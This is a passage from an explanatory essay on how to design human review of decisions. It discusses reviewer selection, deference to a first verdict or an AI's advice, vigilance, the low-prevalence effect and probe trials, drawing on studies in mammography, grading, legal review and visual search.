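An organisation that has to choose between two reviewers may be tempted to take the more accurate one. Suppose Reviewer A errs on 1% of the easy cases in the workload and 30% of the hard ones, while Reviewer B errs on 8% of both:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| First decision-maker's errors missed | 122 (21%) | 46 (8%) |
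| Disagreements to settle | 726 | 1,287 |

B makes twice as many errors as A but misses fewer than half as many of the first decision-maker's errors. Using B also leads to 561 more disagreements. If nobody can settle those reliably, or if each one takes an hour of an expert's time, A may still be the better choice.

Among the anti-missile programs, one from Virginia failed on 323 of the million cases. One California program failed on only 936 cases, but these included all 323. A second California program failed on 9,656 cases but gave the right answer on 287 of the 323. The second California program would have been a far more useful check on the Virginia program than the first, even though it was less reliable.

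To compare candidates, an organisation can collect cases that the first decision-maker is known to have got wrong and have each candidate judge them without seeing the first verdict. Mixing in cases that the first decision-maker got right would expose a candidate who objects to everything. With 100 known errors, A would miss about 21 and B about 8. With only 25, we would expect A to miss about 5 and B about 2, and chance could easily reverse that order.

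The known errors used to test a reviewer should include some that came to light without an earlier reviewer's objection, such as cancers diagnosed between screenings or program faults reported by customers. If they all come from an earlier reviewer's objections, the test leaves out everything that reviewer missed, and a new reviewer who misses the same kinds of errors would do well on it.

Models from different companies, and even of different designs, have turned out to share many errors, so using a different model as the reviewer is weak evidence that it will err on different cases. Having the reviewer use different evidence or a different method is more promising. For the loop that stops one item too early, running the program on an input that exposes the error would be a better check than asking another programmer to read the code.

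## Predict when the reviewer will defer

The reviewer in the previous calculations judged every case without knowing the first verdict. Many real reviewers know it and sometimes defer to it. To predict how many errors they will miss, an organisation needs to know how often they defer and whether they defer mostly in hard cases.

### When deference is reasonable

Suppose a second radiologist studies a faint shadow and, from the image alone, puts the chance that it needs further tests at 60%. The first radiologist has called the image normal, and is right about 75% of shadows like this one. The second radiologist can work out whether to object:

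odds that an objection is right = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the reviewer's confidence from their own evidence, and q is the share of similar cases that the first decision-maker gets right. The odds that an objection is right are 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5, or a one-in-three chance, so the second radiologist should accept "normal". If the image showed a large, spiky mass and the second radiologist were 99% sure, the odds would be 33 to 1. The formula assumes conditional independence and that the first decision-maker is equally reliable whichever verdict is correct.

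A reviewer who wants to be right should therefore defer whenever q is greater than p. This happens more often in hard cases, because the reviewer's own evidence is weak.

But q also falls in hard cases, and the reviewer may not know by how much. In the invented workload, the first decision-maker is right 94.2% of the time overall but only 60% of the time in hard cases. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the verdict in a hard case is wrong. If the reviewer uses 94.2% for q, the objection seems to have a 20% chance of being right. With the correct figure of 60%, the chance is 73%. A reviewer who relies on the first decision-maker's overall record will therefore drop many good objections.

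Deference can also defeat review when the reviewer knows the right value of q. Two judges who are each right about 60% of hard cases lose no accuracy by copying each other, so an organisation that rewards reviewers only for their own accuracy gives them no reason to disagree. But copying removes the disagreements that would have led somebody to look for the right answer.

### The cost of deference in the workload

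Suppose the reviewer adopts the first verdict on half of the hard cases, chosen at random, and judges the rest independently. Of the first decision-maker's 400 errors in hard cases, the reviewer misses all 200 in the cases where they defer and 40% of the other 200, which is 80. With about four more in the easy cases, the reviewer misses 284 of the 580 errors, or 49%, compared with 28% without deference.

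For any group of equally difficult cases, the calculation is

share of errors missed = g + (1 − g)t

where g is the share of cases in which the reviewer defers and t is the reviewer's error rate when judging alone.

| Hard cases in which the reviewer defers | Errors missed | Share of all errors | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 | 28% | 833 |
| 25% | 224 | 39% | 713 |
| 50% | 284 | 49% | 593 |
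| 75% | 344 | 59% | 473 |
| All | 404 | 70% | 353 |

As the review gets worse, the two judges agree more often, which a manager could mistake for an improvement. Seeded cases would not reveal the problem if they were all easy.

Deference does less damage if the reviewer can tell which objections to drop. Without deference, the reviewer would object in 480 hard cases and be right in half of them. A reviewer who defers at random in half of those cases drops 120 good objections and 120 bad ones. If the reviewer instead dropped 72 good objections and 168 bad ones, they would miss 41% of all errors rather than 49%.

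### Task difficulty and the use of advice

Psychologists usually study advice by asking people for an estimate, giving them somebody else's estimate, and letting them revise their own. The weight on advice is how far they move:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

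In 2007, Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported two experiments in which people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. People relied too little on advice when the photographs were clear and too much when they were blurred. The blur affected the advisers too, so it was no reason to rely on them more. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 over data in other papers, which she denies falsifying, so independent evidence on this question is valuable.

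In 2021, Bogert, Schecter and Watson reported three online experiments with 1,500 participants. Participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds, then received advice labelled either as the average guess of 5,000 others or as the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images. In the first experiment, the weight participants gave the advice was 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones, or 0.08 higher after the researchers controlled for confidence, accuracy and other factors. In all three experiments, the algorithm label increased that weight by nearly 0.04 more on hard photographs than on easy ones.

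In the first two experiments the advice was always correct, so relying on it more for hard photographs was a good strategy. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight, by 0.11 when it supposedly came from a crowd and by more than 0.14 when it supposedly came from an algorithm. But a doubled estimate is easier to doubt than a wrong verdict on a borderline case, which may look as plausible as the right one.

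More recent evidence on difficulty is less clear. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed data from five earlier studies, including one in which 258 people answered trip-planning questions of varying complexity. When the AI's advice was wrong, the share of correct final answers ranged from 21% to 72% across versions of the task and seemed to depend heavily on complexity. The accuracy of the answers people gave before seeing the advice varied in much the same way. On average, wrong advice reduced accuracy from 47.3% to 45.7%, and Liu found no clear evidence that complexity changed the size of this loss. Somebody who saw only the final answers could therefore have mistaken errors caused by difficult questions for deference.

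People's overconfidence on hard questions may also offset the effect of weak evidence. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time but feels 80% sure will defer less than they should under the formula. Difficulty can therefore make a reviewer either more or less likely to defer.

### Mammograms marked by a computer

In a British trial published in 2004, 50 professionals each read 180 sets of mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. They read each set twice, once with and once without R2 ImageChecker, a computer program that marks areas that might contain cancer. On average, the program made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

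Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* to see whether an average effect of about zero hid gains and losses. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the program, and each reader's skill by the share of cancers the reader caught minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled.

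The program raised the hit rate of the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. It lowered the hit rate of the six most skilled readers on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), from 40% to about 26%.

The program did worst on the cancers that readers also found hardest. It correctly marked 82% of the easier ones but only 27% (4 of 15) of the hardest. A reader who took the absence of a mark as a sign of health would therefore have been falsely reassured mostly on the images that were hardest to read.

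Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the program appeared to help or harm, which makes a striking difference easier to find. The loss amounts to about 13 decisions out of 89. People selected for doing unusually well the first time also tend to do worse the next time, with or without a computer. The researchers doubt that this explains the loss, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their hit rates, but six readers are too few to be sure. They also analyzed the cancers the program had marked correctly separately from those it had not, and found no significant effect in either group.

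Two earlier experiments examined the program's mistakes more directly. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The program had marked only 10 of these cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 11 and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers judged the cases with the program's output, and 19 others without it.

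| | With the program | Without the program |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers caught | 52% | 68% |
| Correctly marked cancers caught | 81% | 90% |
| Wrongly marked cancers caught | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked cancers caught | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 90% | 86% |

The gap was biggest for unmarked cancers. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but even with those six excluded, readers with the program caught only 33% of unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

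The researchers added the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the readers, since the group without the program also did better on correctly marked cancers, although that difference was not significant.

If we treat each group's averages as the results of one reader, d′ is about 1.3 with the program and 1.5 without it, and the criterion c is about 0.6 with it and 0.3 without it. On this calculation, the shift in criterion explains most of the gap in cancers caught. Readers with the program seem to have wanted more evidence before recalling a woman. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers noticed an abnormality but decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it. They also think readers may have paid less attention to unmarked images, which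 is a failure of vigilance rather than deference.

### Trust that reviewers learned elsewhere

All 20 readers who used the program in that experiment had taken part in the 2004 trial, where between 8% and 25% of the unmarked cases in each set of 60 contained cancer. In the new set, 33% did. The readers may have learned a sensible rule from one mix of cases and then applied it to another where it worked less well. The same could happen to a reviewer who spends months checking easy cases and then receives a batch of hard ones.

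One study that Liu reanalysed shows how quickly such a rule can fail. Chess players chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For some players, the share of good suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after the first 20 trials. Their final choices were good in 70% of the ten trials before the change, 21% of the next five and 33% of the five after that. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's suggestions showed no comparable change in quality.

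Those players were adjusting to a sudden drop in quality, but a reviewer of hard cases has to learn that an adviser is reliable on some cases and unreliable on others. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people care if an AI's errors are on easy tasks or hard ones. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

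More errors led to lower bids, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen errors on easy diagrams ($0.23 on average) and those who had seen errors on hard ones ($0.25).

This experiment measured how much people would pay for a tool, not whether they would notice its mistakes. Anthis and colleagues also compared average bids over all the new diagrams. People may have become warier of the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong, as a reviewer needs to, but an average would not show it.

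### How often wrong advice replaces a right answer

Experimenters can estimate deference by comparing people's accuracy without advice to their accuracy with wrong advice. If people would get a share a of cases right on their own, and copy wrong advice in a share g of cases, their accuracy falls to (1 − g)a. The proportion of right answers they lose is therefore an estimate of g.

Two more studies in Liu's reanalysis allow this comparison. In one, 244 people made judgements about art, and in the other, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made judgements in their field. Each person judged 24 cases before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was wrong in five.

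In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a hint, supposedly from either people or an AI, and half of the hints were wrong. An earlier group without hints had been right 67% of the time.

| Task | Right without advice | Right with wrong advice | Right answers lost |
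|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked cancers (Alberdi and colleagues) | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Art (Liu) | 51% | 34% | 34% |
| Wrongly marked cancers (Alberdi and colleagues) | 66% | 53% | 20% |
| Faces (Pearson and colleagues) | 67% | 57% | 15% |
| Dermatology (Liu) | 51% | 44% | 14% |
| Trip planning (Liu) | 47% | 46% | 3% |

Deference in half of the hard cases is therefore near the top of the range. If the reviewer in the workload deferred in 15% of the hard cases, they would miss 34% of all errors instead of 49%. The estimates for cancers and faces compare different groups of people, so they are rougher than the others. The table also cannot show that difficulty causes deference, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

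Pearson and colleagues report that participants followed an average of 30.3 of the 40 correct hints but only 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones, and conclude that participants used the hints strategically. However, someone who ignored every hint and was right 67% of the time would agree with 26.8 correct hints and 13.2 wrong ones, a slightly larger gap. The reported gap therefore shows that participants could judge faces, but not that they could tell good hints from bad. A better sign that the hints influenced them is that they agreed with 47.6 of the 80 hints, when they would have agreed with about 40 if they had ignored them.

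The art study raises a similar doubt. Participants gave up an initially right answer about 33% of the time when the AI was wrong, and an initially wrong answer about 31% of the time when the AI was right. For the dermatology professionals, the figures were 15% and 10%. In both studies, wrong advice changed people's minds at least as often as right advice did, although the cases the AI got wrong may have differed from the rest.

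### A colleague's verdict or an AI's

A reviewer may treat the same wrong verdict differently depending on where it came from. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked teachers in Greece to review student work that already had a deliberately wrong mark. The researchers varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers took part and that the exercises matched each teacher's subject.

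Goulas and colleagues measured the gap between the teacher's revised mark and an objective one. When the original mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. For example, if teachers left harsh marks 5 points too low on average under the colleague label, they would leave them 6.1 points too low under the AI label. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

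Teachers attributed more ability and responsibility to the AI when its mark was harsh, and a statistical analysis suggests these beliefs explain over half the effect. But the researchers did not vary the beliefs directly, so something else may have influenced both the beliefs and the marks.

Pearson and colleagues found no such difference. People who thought the hints about faces came from an AI followed 48.4 of them on average, and those who thought the hints came from people followed 46.9, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The two experiments are compatible, because Goulas and colleagues found an effect for only one direction of error. An organisation that replaces a human first decision-maker with an AI shouldn't assume that its reviewers will defer more, or that they will defer as before.

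Neither experiment varied difficulty. The Greek experiment is a good test of whether teachers correct a definite error, because it had an objective mark, but it cannot show what they would do with an essay that deserves either a 7 or an 8. Pearson and colleagues chose faces that between 64% and 84% of people had already judged correctly, which excludes very easy faces and misleading ones.

### Reviewers who resist advice

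Some reviewers catch most of the mistakes in the advice they receive. American courts often grant default judgments, which are rulings against people who have not responded to a claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements. Half of the reviews used an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the case files.

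Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and took about 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unassisted students had judged correctly. The researchers found that the harm from this over-reliance was smaller than the benefit of the good advice.

Many of these cases were hard because the evidence was difficult to find. An average case had about 55 pages, and the students had ten minutes. The assistant helped most with tasks such as finding the date of the last payment, where accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. Once a student has the right page, the date is usually easy to check. A radiologist already has the whole image in view, so pointing out a faint shadow doesn't make it similarly easy to check.

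The requirement to trace who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and the gain there was only five points, which was not statistically significant. Students found half of the six defects of this kind with or without the assistant. Six defects are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to expect the same benefit in cases that are hard to judge even with all the evidence.

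Other reviewers give advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. If two judges who are each right 60% of the time make independent errors, a verdict they agree on is right 69% of the time. If both are responding to the same misleading shadow, their agreement adds almost no evidence that the verdict is right. Radiologists who overlook this may become too confident in their own wrong verdict when the AI agrees with it.

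Reviewers who underweight advice may still fail to check a case independently. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to an AI's predictions but also made less effort when the AI was confident. One of the researchers told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people mainly overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Such a reviewer might reject good advice on one case and barely examine the next because the AI was confident.

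### What reviewers say and what they do

An organisation can't find out how often its reviewers defer just by asking them. Pearson and colleagues asked participants how they had used hints about faces. Those who said they had always used the hints agreed with only 49.7 of the 80 hints on average. Those who said they had read the hints but not used them agreed with 43.5, slightly more than the 40 we would expect from people who ignored them.

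Stated trust can mislead in the same way. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers in the Greek experiment expressed distrust of AI. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh mark from an AI were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology. An organisation might have chosen these same people to supervise an AI.

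In the diagram experiment, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, but their bids did not differ significantly. In the mammography experiment, only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although it had missed about two-thirds, up from about a third. Five said its marks had been more useful than before.

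A direct test is more reliable. An organisation can take the same mix of known errors and correct verdicts it would use to compare candidate reviewers, keep only the hard cases, and randomly assign reviewers to see or not see the first verdicts. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors without the verdicts and 30% with them, they lose half their good objections, which corresponds to the 50% row for the workload. With 100 errors in each group, the margin of error on that 30-point drop would be about 13 points, or more if the same few reviewers judged all the cases. The organisation should test easy cases separately.

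## Keep the reviewer alert when errors are rare

A reviewer who never sees the first verdict cannot defer to it, but can still miss an error by searching too briefly or requiring too much evidence before objecting. Both mistakes are more likely when errors are rare, as in the easy cases of the invented workload, where 98 of every 100 verdicts need no correction.

Researchers separate three effects that can make reviewers miss rare errors, though people often blame lost concentration. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a session goes on. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it can occur even in a short session. Complacency is a failure to check a machine closely because it has usually been right. An organisation needs to know which effect it faces, because a break that helps a tired reviewer may do little for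 one who has learned that errors are rare.

### Detection over a long session

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. To study the problem, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. Klein and Feltmate (2025) add in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

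Psychologists still disagree about whether a tired observer loses sensitivity or adopts a stricter criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that either change can lower the detection rate. The distinction matters because an observer who has lost sensitivity probably needs rest, whereas a new instruction might be enough to correct a criterion.

In 1995, Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 standard deviations over a session. Critics replied that some of this loss could be an artefact. Suppose an observer's true sensitivity, d′, stays at 3. The observer detects 69% of signals at first and 50% later, after adopting a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. The true false-alarm rate is below 1% in both periods, so the observer may well make no false alarms in 100 opportunities. A false-alarm rate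 of zero would make d′ infinite, so researchers commonly replace it with half an error, here 0.5%. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.1 to 2.6, although only the criterion has changed.

Thomson and colleagues tested this objection by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they included some words for other creatures, which people were more likely to report by mistake. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every word, but not when they compared the four-legged animals only with the other creatures. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts and brief, complete lapses of attention occur, but think it would be wrong to dismiss every reported loss of sensitivity.

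Many of these experiments also used signals that vanished after a moment. In 1971, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. Unlike radar watchers, reviewers can usually keep an essay or a scan in front of them until they reach a verdict.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited viewing time. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when a target was present in 50% of trials, 16% when it was present in 10%, and 30% when it was present in 1%, as Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

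Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later proposed two causes. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, so they may never look at the target. They also need more evidence before they call something a target, so they may look straight at one and decide it is harmless. Eye-tracking research supports the first explanation. When targets are rare, people make fewer eye movements and more often fail to look at the target.

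*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this happens to radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an American hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each inserted case was read by one of 14 radiologists. Six later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study.

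| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The difference in recalls of healthy women was not statistically significant. If we treat each row of readings as one reader's work, d′ was about 1.4 and the criterion c about 0.2 in the clinic, compared with about 1.8 and −0.3 in the laboratory. The radiologists therefore seem to have wanted more evidence in the clinic, and may also have searched less thoroughly.

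The laboratory session lasted about three hours, so a decline over time cannot easily explain why the radiologists did better there. But the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. For example, a mistake in the laboratory could not harm a patient, and the radiologists knew it was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They could not run a better-controlled test in the clinic, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients suddenly had cancer.

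*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, measured against the variation between participants. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. The shift in criterion was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices, so experience may not protect a reviewer.

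The shift was larger, by about one standard deviation, when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Reviewers seldom get such immediate feedback, so many laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much rare targets affect them. The average shift may also be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

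### The cost of a stricter criterion

When a reviewer adopts a stricter criterion for objecting, they catch fewer errors, and the drop is larger for subtle errors than for obvious ones. Suppose the reviewer objects when the evidence that a verdict is wrong exceeds the criterion. Suppose also that this evidence averages 0 for correct verdicts, 1 for subtle errors and 3 for obvious errors, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

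| | Criterion at 1 | Criterion at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors missed | 2% | 7% |
| Subtle errors missed | 50% | 69% |
| Correct verdicts that draw an objection | 16% | 7% |

Raising the criterion makes the reviewer miss about 4 more of every 100 obvious errors, but 19 more of every 100 subtle ones. The difference arises because the criterion moves through the middle of the bell curve for subtle errors, where there are many cases, but only through the thin tail for obvious errors.

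Suppose the 180 errors in the workload's easy cases are obvious and the 400 in its hard cases are subtle. The stricter criterion raises the number of missed errors from 204 to 289, and about nine-tenths of the additional ones are in hard cases. It also reduces needless objections from about 1,495 to 629. The reviewer avoids about ten needless objections for each extra error missed, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does less than about ten times as much harm as a needless objection.

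The best criterion depends on both rarity and harm. A reviewer should object when

L > [(1 − p) / p] × (harm of a needless objection / harm of a missed error)

where p is the share of verdicts that are wrong, and L is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the verdict were wrong than if it were right. When errors are rare, p is small and the reviewer should want stronger evidence. But if 1% of verdicts are wrong and a missed error does 99 times as much harm as a needless objection, the reviewer should object as soon as the evidence favours an error at all.

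The formula also shows why using the same criterion for every case works badly. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a reviewer should require L to exceed 1.5 in the hard cases, where 40% of verdicts are wrong. A reviewer who considers only the overall error rate of 5.8% will require L to exceed 16. With the bell curves above, that reviewer would miss 99% of the subtle errors instead of 46%.

### When clear cases become rare

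Rarity can also make people less strict. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. As blue dots became rare, people widened their idea of "blue" and began to include some dots they had earlier called purple. The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change.

A reviewer of moderation decisions might do the same. While moderators are leaving up plain insults, the reviewer may accept their verdicts on sarcastic comments as defensible. Once the moderators stop making obvious mistakes, those same verdicts may look wrong. Suppose the reviewer always objects to the most doubtful 5% of verdicts. If the share of wrong verdicts falls from 5% to 1%, at least four out of five objections will be to verdicts that are right or defensible. The overturn rate will stay at 5%, so a manager who relies on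 it won't see that the moderators have improved.

Feedback seems to partly determine whether people become stricter or less strict when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people widened the rare category when they received no feedback, but narrowed it when they did. People without feedback may wonder whether they have forgotten what they are looking for, whereas those with feedback can see that targets really are rare. However, in tests with road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the shift towards a stricter criterion but did not reliably make people less strict.

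An organisation therefore can't assume which way its reviewers' standards will shift. It can find out by mixing the same borderline cases into their work before and after the error rate falls, with enough time in between for them to forget the cases. If they object to more of these cases the second time, their concept of an error has probably widened.

### Complacency towards a reliable machine

In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Occasionally the system failed to correct a fault, and the participant had to step in. Participants noticed far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it alternated between high and low. The average failure rate was the same in both cases, so rarity can't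 explain the difference.

When participants only had to monitor the system, the gap disappeared and they noticed most failures. This suggests the effect depended on the competing tasks. A reviewer who checks an AI's verdicts while answering customers' emails is in a similar position, so setting aside time for review may help more than telling the reviewer to be careful.

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, later objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. Somebody who checks a reliable system once a minute and spends the rest of the time on more urgent work may be dividing their attention sensibly, but will still miss a failure that starts and ends between checks. To show complacency, an investigator has to show that the person checked less often than the risk justified.

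Tracking where people look measures how they search more directly than counting misses does. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched an image before a computer program marked the suspicious areas. They looked at less of the image than people who had no program to help them. The program had not marked anything yet, so merely expecting help seems to have made them search less. If the program then failed to mark a faint tumour, it may be that nobody had looked at that part of the image.

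### Mammograms read in opposite orders

If radiologists tire over a session, two who read the same batch in the same order will both be tired when they reach the last mammograms. A simple remedy would be for the second radiologist to read the batch in reverse. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, a randomised trial with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women at 46 English screening centres.

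Using opposite orders made no difference to how many cancers the readers found. According to HealthManagement (2016), readers recalled 4.14% of women when they used opposite orders and 4.17% when they used the same order. They disagreed about 3.43% of women with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order. At most centres, the second reader could find out the first reader's decision, which might have weakened any benefit. A more basic explanation is that there was little fatigue to correct, because the readers did not find fewer cancers as a session went on.

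Batches in the trial typically contained about 35 women, but many readers worked through several without a break. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's data to examine runs of up to 200 women. They counted only the decisions of first readers, who had no colleague's decision to defer to. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds at the start of a run to 55 seconds at the 200th woman, and the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. The share of women in whom readers found cancer did not change significantly.

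When two readers worked through the same batch in opposite directions, both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went along, so differences between the women do not explain these trends.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which the detection of cancer fell slightly but significantly. The two sets of results may be more alike than they look. The English analysis estimated that each additional five women multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 women, that compounds to the figures in this table:

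| Change over the first 100 women | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | about −4% (−11% to +2%) | −5% |
| Women recalled | −21% | −19% (healthy women only) |

The English data therefore rule out a large decline in detection, but not one as small as the decline found in Norway. In both countries, readers avoided many needless recalls while missing few or no additional cancers, so they seem to have gradually adopted a stricter criterion for recall. Any additional cancers they missed were probably faint.

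These results are a good reason not to impose frequent breaks on experienced reviewers who set their own pace. European rules limit airport baggage screeners to 20 or 30 minutes of continuous viewing. But in one airport study, screeners who could choose when to stop, up to an hour, detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. Their detection declined when bags arrived quickly, so reviewers who have to keep up with a queue may need more protection.

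A steady detection rate also does not show that the reviewer finds most errors. Cancer is as rare at the start of a session as at the end, so the low-prevalence effect could make a radiologist miss the same large share of cancers throughout.

### Breaks and feedback

In most laboratory experiments, breaks slow the decline in detection, whether people choose them or the experimenter imposes them. But they do not always restore performance. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, a small study, people watched for targets for 30 minutes, took a break and continued for another ten. Their sensitivity after the break was still lower than in the first ten minutes.

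Breaks may also change the criterion reviewers apply. English mammogram readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, and the rate fell again as they continued. A screening service worried about needless recalls might prefer fewer breaks, while one more worried about missing faint cancers might want readers to recall more readily, as they do after a break. However, the English data do not show that readers found more cancers after breaks.

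Feedback can help if people receive it at intervals. In an 18-minute experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 0.40 standard deviations among people who received periodic feedback and by 1.09 among those who did not. The feedback group's criterion also became less strict over time than the other group's. In the low-prevalence experiments, by contrast, feedback after every trial made people stricter. The timing may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed, and Caruso and colleagues found only one publication that allowed them to test feedback by block.

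The content of the feedback matters too. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. An organisation that copied this would have to mislead its reviewers and then deal with their needless objections. Honest feedback requires knowing the correct answers, which can take a long time to arrive.

### Probe trials and catch trials

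An organisation can also plant errors among the cases under review, so that reviewers see them more often. In a probe trial, the reviewer checks a planted case that contains a target and gets feedback afterwards. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards shows the screener that they were added. Airports use this mainly to train and monitor screeners, but it may also help them notice real weapons.

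In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 10% of the 250 real trials. When they scattered 50 probe trials among the real ones, raising the overall share of trials with a T to 25%, students found significantly more of the Ts in the real trials. False alarms stayed below about 2%. A single block of 50 extra trials, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

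But the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, probes helped most with the letter that appeared in them more often. Eye tracking showed that students were drawn to shapes resembling that letter but did not inspect more shapes overall. A final experiment suggested that probes worked by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback alone.

So probes for a reviewer of hard cases should resemble the subtle errors that the organisation most wants to catch. Probes with large, obvious tumours might teach a radiologist to look for tumours like those. A hospital could find subtler probes among old mammograms, as Evans and colleagues did. Some of the cases they inserted were mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal, although the cancer was visible in retrospect.

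Probes also add work. To raise the share of errors in the invented workload from 5.8% to 25%, as in the letter experiment, an organisation would have to add 2,560 known errors to the 10,000 cases. It might get more from the same effort by having a second person review some of the real cases.

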